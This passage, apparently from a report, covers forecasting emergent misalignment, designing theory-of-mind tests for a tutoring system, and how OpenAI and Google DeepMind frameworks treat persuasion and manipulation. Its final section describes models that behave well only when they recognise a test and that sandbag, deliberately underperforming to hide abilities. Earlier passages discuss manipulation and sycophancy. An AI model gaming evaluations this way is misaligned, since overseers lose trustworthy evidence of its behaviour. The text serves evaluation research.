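Strong language models were almost useless as forecasters by themselves, which fits reports that emergent misalignment surprised experts. But the data contained most of the information needed to make the forecasts. The regression relied mainly on $B$, which had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared after fine-tuning. A dataset that strongly encourages any one kind of bad behaviour tends to cause several others too, as we would expect if the persona explanation is right.

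An AUROC of 0.80 still leaves many errors. The failure appeared in about 22% of the test cases. Someone who knew only this figure and always gave a probability of 0.22 would have an average squared error of $0.22 \times 0.78 = 0.172$. The forecaster's was 0.134, an improvement of 22%. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, it classified 69.7% of the cases correctly. If it were equally accurate on both kinds, then at the original rate of 22% only about 39% of its warnings would be right:

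$$\frac{0.22 \times 0.697}{0.22 \times 0.697 + 0.78 \times 0.303} \approx 0.39$$

This might be good enough for deciding which datasets people should examine more closely, but throwing away every dataset that triggered a warning would be expensive.

Chen and colleagues also tried to improve training data by removing the examples their method flagged from 1,000 conversations in UltraChat, a public dataset that had passed OpenAI's own filter. The filtered data led to the least misalignment on multiple-choice questions for all four models tested, with one tie. The benefit was unclear when an automated auditor held long conversations with one of the models, GPT-4.1. Misalignment rose by 0.09 with filtering and by 0.13 without it, and the margins of error overlapped. Multiple-choice questions may be a poor measure of how badly a model behaves in conversation.

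The experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time. OpenAI's April update combined new reward signals with other changes during reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that such a forecaster works in that setting. The method also predicts only whether a failure will increase, not by how much. Forecasting the result of warmth training, for instance, would require distinguishing an extra 1% of errors from an extra 12%.

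Somebody must also name the failure in advance. OpenAI could have asked for a forecast of sycophancy in 2025, since its staff already worried about it. Before Betley's accidental discovery, few people would have thought to ask whether training a model on insecure code would lead it to give advice about antifreeze. The general rating $B$ might help with such cases, because it rises when data push a model towards any kind of misbehaviour on the list. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this by leaving some failures out when fitting the forecaster and checking whether it still flags the datasets that cause them.

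## Designing and testing socially capable systems

Forecasters can warn only of failures that someone has already identified, so a team that builds a socially capable system still has to test it broadly. A team building a tutor that notices what each pupil has misunderstood, for example, needs a good test first, because it will use the scores to choose between designs and check its forecasts. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from open models with up to 70 billion parameters and closed models from 2025 or earlier, whereas companies' rules on persuasion apply to their newest models.

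### A test protocol

Tests of belief tracking have gone wrong in known ways, and the team can guard against each of them.

| Precaution | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|
| Pair every false-belief story with a true-belief control, using both explicit and implicit cues | The model always names the first location, or does so whenever it reads "thinks" |
| Ask where the object is at the start and at the end | The model can't follow the story, so its answers about beliefs mean little |
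| Change the wording and the setting | The model reacts to a phrase such as "while he is away" |
| Use formats that the training data lacked, such as conversations or lists of who knows a fact | The model has learned a template |
| Search the questions for simple rules that predict the answers | A model can pass without tracking beliefs |
| Have the model deal with someone whose knowledge it has to discover | The model answers questions about beliefs but doesn't use the answers |
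| Give the same items to people | The item is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong |

The team should search for shortcuts first, because a flaw in the questions spoils every later result, and it can find such a flaw without running its own model.

The team should report scores for false-belief and true-belief stories separately, and also count the pairs in which the model gets both stories right. If the tutor answers 90% of the false-belief stories and 40% of the true-belief stories correctly, its average is 65%, but it gets both right in only 30% to 40% of the pairs. A model that gives the same answer to both stories gets no pairs right, and one that guesses at random gets 25%. Scoring by pairs can make gradual progress look sudden, so the team should keep the log-odds too.

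Small differences take many stories to measure. For two models that score around 70%, measuring the gap to within 3 points either way takes about

$$n = 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}800$$

independent stories per model, more than nine times as many as the 192 passages.

Changing the wording can cause new problems. Hu and colleagues point out that psychologists have traditionally acted out such stories for children with dolls or puppets, so the children saw what happened. People who read a story instead assume that the writer included each detail for a reason. If a tester tries to fix an item by adding that Sam can't smell what is in the transparent bag, readers may conclude that she has to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that testers state which other skills an item requires and add control conditions for them. For example,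 a tester could test whether the model knows that people can see through clear plastic.

How hard the test should be depends on its purpose. Hu and colleagues want scientific tests to isolate theory of mind from skills such as reading long texts, but they accept the harshest tests for products that could cause emotional or physical harm. The tutor will face rambling conversations whether or not the test includes them. If it loses track of a pupil's beliefs after twenty messages, the team has a problem, even if the cause is poor memory rather than poor theory of mind.

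### Testing in conversation

The narrator of a written story reports who saw what, but a tutor has to find out what a student knows. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track beliefs but had difficulty using them to choose suitable actions. OpenAI's o3 later failed at a persuasion game when it had to ask a program what the program knew.

The team can build the equivalent of a true-belief control into a conversation. Suppose two simulated pupils both write that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. One believes you add the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. The other knows the right method but wasn't paying attention. A tutor that gives both the same lecture has reacted to the wrong answer and ignored the belief behind it. A good tutor would set another sum first, then explain the method only to the pupil who needs it. The team should follow this with trials on real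 pupils, because they behave less consistently than simulated ones.

Conversations also make a test harder to memorise, but only if the scenarios keep changing. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one way to produce new ones. A language model rebuilt 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam in simplified form, while people played the results and suggested corrections. A new game takes about half an hour to make, and the team keeps 90% of the games private.

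Each of 106 people played ten games for two minutes per game, and seven models played every game three times. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the games paused every second while they chose their next moves. The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This is a geometric mean, so very low scores count heavily. A model at 1% of the human level on a third of the games and 25% on the rest would average about 8.5%.

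Three people rated each game on seven demands, including social reasoning, and models did worse on games that required more of it. This is weak evidence about theory of mind, because a game that requires social reasoning may also require memory and planning, and models did poorly on games that required those too. The models tested, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest. A team could use the same method for its tutor by generating new pupils with new misconceptions and keeping most of them private.

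### Comparing a system with people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general protocol. It divides intelligence into ten faculties, including social cognition, which covers reading social cues, theory of mind, and social skills such as cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. For each faculty, testers would give a system and a group of people the same many tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

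Burnell and colleagues want private tasks that target a specific ability and vary in format and difficulty. They also ask for an independent organisation to check the tasks and results, which matters when a company is testing its own product. They would test the whole system, including its instructions and tools. If the tutor keeps notes on each pupil, it should have those notes during the test.

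Their protocol doesn't require true-belief controls or a search for shortcuts, although a tester could use both to show that a task measures the intended ability. They judge a system by what it accomplishes and leave open how it does so, whereas Hu and colleagues want tests that target the underlying computation. Paired stories are useful under either view because they rule out some simple computations without anyone looking inside the model.

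The human comparison is the most demanding part. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The existing human data for the 192 passages would be inadequate even if the sample were representative, because each person answered only one passage. Each person therefore scored either 0% or 100%, and nobody can tell from those scores what share of people a model scoring 75% would beat. Having each person read fifty stories would solve this, but readers might notice the pattern after the first few.

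A single score for social cognition would also hide the individual strengths that a safety team most needs to know about. A system that outperformed 30% of people on theory of mind and 95% on persuasion would average 62.5%, which looks unremarkable. Burnell and colleagues leave the scoring method open, so testers could report each ability separately. So far they have published a plan without results for any system, and they list social cognition among the areas where existing benchmarks leave large gaps.

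### How much a few training runs can tell

With a test in hand, the team can try to forecast. Training success depends partly on the random seed, so the team should repeat its small pilot runs. If each run has a probability $p$ of acquiring the ability, then all $n$ runs succeed with probability $p^n$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $p$ at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

$$p^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

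| Number of runs, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

One successful run shows little more than that success is possible. One failed run is just as uninformative, since it is compatible with a success rate of up to 95%. If nine of ten runs succeed, the lower bound on the success rate is 61%. These figures apply to further runs of the same size with the same recipe, and extending them to a larger model requires an additional assumption.

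If the runs fall into two clusters, the team should forecast both rather than only the average. Suppose it expects a 70% chance that the large model will learn to track beliefs and score 85%, and a 30% chance that it won't and will score 50%. The average is 74.5%, which would be about 10 points too low if the model learns to track beliefs and about 25 points too high if it doesn't.

Frontier developers can't afford many full-size training runs, because the company could use that money to train a better model. Pilot runs are much cheaper. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the text costs a hundredth as much to train, and ten such runs cost a tenth as much as the main run.

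But pilots have to be large enough to show the ability at all. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model needed about 300 billion tokens to settle above chance on the belief passages. That is

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{22}$$

Ten runs would take about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, somewhat more than the largest run in Marin's Delphi series. This is about 0.1% of the compute a company would need for a main run of $10^{26}$ FLOPs, but most university groups couldn't afford it.

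A team can save compute by repeating only part of the training. It can take one checkpoint from the middle of training and continue it several times with the data in different orders. This shows how much chance affects the results from that point on, though it probably understates the total effect because the copies share their early training. The team can also repeat only the fine-tuning, which makes sense if it hopes to add the ability at that stage.

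### Testing checkpoints and recording forecasts

During the main run, the team can test checkpoints and stop or change course if the results are bad. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a related procedure for dangerous abilities. The company checks versions of a model for large gains after post-training and runs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a critical level. It also sets alert thresholds below that level, which should give a warning if the model might reach it before the next full assessment.

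Suppose the critical score on some test is 80, and scores have never risen by more than 8 points between assessments. An alert set at 72 would then go off before a model reached 80. This doesn't require a precise forecast, but it assumes that future gains won't be much larger than past ones. The sharp jumps in small models and the late shift in OLMo 2's belief scores give reason to doubt that. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or change the thresholds if progress speeds up, but this helps only if it notices the speedup in time.

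The team should also record its forecast before training. The forecast should specify the model, the stage of training, the exact test and the margin, with separate predictions for false and true beliefs. A company that wants to keep its plans secret can publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast and reveal the contents later.

For example, the team might give a 70% probability that the finished model will name the first location at least 40 points more often in false-belief stories than in the controls. The usual penalty for a forecast $q$ is

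$$(q - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The team's penalty is 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, whereas always saying 50% costs 0.25. One result can't show whether 70% was a good estimate. The team needs a record of many forecasts, along with a simple rival such as "the new model will score the same as the last one". If it can't beat that rival, its scaling formulas aren't adding anything.

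### Choosing where the ability comes from

The team also has to decide how the tutor will track beliefs. The team can rely on what a language model learns in training, write an explicit belief tracker, or combine the two.

| Design | What engineers can inspect | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned ability | The model's written reasoning, which may not reflect how it reached the answer | Examples and training, then usually one call per question | Any text, but with unpredictable errors on unfamiliar kinds |
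| Explicit belief tracker | Every recorded belief and the rule that changes it | Engineers' time, plus more records as beliefs become nested | Only situations that the rules foresee |
| Mixture | The possible explanations and their probabilities, but not how the model chose them | Often many calls per question (about 30 for AutoToM) | Wide, as long as the language model reads the situation correctly |

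Other hybrid systems give the language model a smaller role. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 system by Tang and Belle, who fine-tuned a model to translate problems into formal logic and had a separate program do the reasoning. An engineer can check the translation line by line, but errors still have to be spotted by a person.

A mixture would suit the fractions tutor, because teachers can list the common misconceptions. Suppose 20% of pupils believe that you add the tops and the bottoms. Such a pupil writes 2/5 with probability 0.9, and any other pupil with probability 0.05. After seeing 2/5, the tutor should put the probability of the misconception at

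$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.82$$

It then asks for 1/4 + 1/4, and the pupil correctly answers 1/2. If a pupil with the misconception would get this right with probability 0.1 and any other pupil with probability 0.95, the estimate falls to 0.32. Teachers can read and correct these numbers, and the language model only has to hold the conversation and interpret the replies.

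Nobody can write such a list for a negotiator or a companion app, so the developer has to rely more on learned ability and test it more thoroughly. An explicit record also has the advantage that its designers decide what it contains. The tutor's record could include misconceptions about fractions and leave out whether a pupil is lonely. The language model might still pick up on loneliness in the conversation, but the system wouldn't store it.

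### More theory of mind, for better or worse

A tutor that knows what a pupil wrongly believes can correct the mistake, and a dishonest salesman could use the same information to choose the lie most likely to work. Burnell and colleagues include deception and persuasion among the social skills of a generally intelligent system, but note that people could consider both harmful in some contexts.

OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, the Model Spec, reflect both sides. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised the rules around five values on 29 October 2026. One of these, faithfulness to human intent, requires a model to understand what people intend and value instead of following their words literally, which takes a good deal of theory of mind. Another, human agency, means the model should help users make their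 own decisions. OpenAI admitted that its models don't yet fully follow the new rules.

A developer worried about manipulation might want to weaken the model's theory of mind. This might not prevent manipulation, as o3's success at persuading people suggests, and it would make the model worse at noticing when a user is joking, confused or desperate. But o3's conversations were short. Deceiving someone for months probably requires remembering what they know, so weak belief tracking might offer some protection against long-running fraud.

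The developer can measure manipulation directly instead. In a study described in March, Google DeepMind (2026) measured people's attitudes and randomly assigned them to a condition without AI or to one of two with AI, called explicit and non-explicit steering. The researchers then measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour. They distinguished efficacy, how well a model manipulates people, from propensity, how readily it tries. This distinction matters for design because a model that can manipulate people but rarely does so on its own is mainly dangerous when someone tells it to, while one that often tries is a danger to ordinary users.

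### What the companies' rules say about persuasion

OpenAI has changed its position on persuasion more than once. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the dangers the company tracked. The top risk level, Critical, was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) dropped persuasion from its list of risks. OpenAI explained that the framework covers a specific kind of severe harm and that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria. The company said it would handle the risk through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

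The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion partly calls for a response from society, but thought OpenAI should still track it. Fortune (2025) reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. This is especially relevant to persuasion because post-training can make a model much more persuasive, so a test of the original could badly underestimate a fine-tuned version.

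OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI defines three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for biological and similar weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory. It would rely mostly on monitoring models after release instead of testing them beforehand.

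Google DeepMind moved in the other direction, adding a critical level for harmful manipulation to the third version of its framework on 22 September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The first two versions had appeared in May 2024 and February 2025. Version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, keeps the new level. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company still describes the level as exploratory. It added a lower level that triggers earlier precautions for some other dangers, but not for manipulation. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach the manipulation level, arguing that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself.

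The two companies thus disagree mainly about when to look for the problem. OpenAI has a point that a test can't recreate an influence operation, which depends on how many accounts spread the messages and who sees them. But experiments with tens of thousands of people have measured how persuasive a model is, and a company could run a smaller experiment before release. Monitoring starts only after the model is in use, and a developer can't monitor copies of an open model on other people's computers. Monitoring can also be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. That monitoring responds mainly to cyber risks, but the figure gives some idea of the cost of close supervision.

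Neither company has published a score at which it would hold back a model for being too manipulative. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article about the latest version, criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with limited outside accountability. OpenAI's rules may change again, since it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI both use written principles to guide their models' behaviour, which Anthropic calls a constitution and OpenAI calls the Model Spec. These principles give a model a standard to follow, but companies still need to test whether it does.

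### Models that recognise a test

All these tests lose value if the model can tell that someone is testing it. Suppose a model manipulates users in 10% of real conversations, recognises 80% of test conversations, and behaves well whenever it recognises one. Testers would see manipulation in only 2% of test conversations. In a test of 100 conversations, they would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

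A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which developers call sandbagging. OpenAI made it a subject of research in its 2025 framework. The lowest tier for loss of control in the governance framework already includes models that can recognise a test when prompted and do worse when told to. Google DeepMind watches for models with enough situational awareness and skill at avoiding oversight that the company can't rule out a serious loss of human control.

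If a model recognizes that it is being tested, a high score on well-designed items is still fair evidence that it can reason about beliefs, because it can't easily fake right answers to hard questions. But a low score becomes weaker evidence that it lacks this ability, and a clean record on manipulation becomes weaker evidence that it doesn't tend to manipulate people. OpenAI treats the results of one-time tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, although its stated reason is that people may later find better ways to use the model.

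Testers can make test conversations resemble real ones and compare the results with what monitoring finds after release. If a model flatters users much more in real use than it did in tests, testers should doubt the test results. But models may become better at recognizing tests as their social abilities improve, because guessing that a stranger's question is really a test takes some understanding of what the stranger wants.
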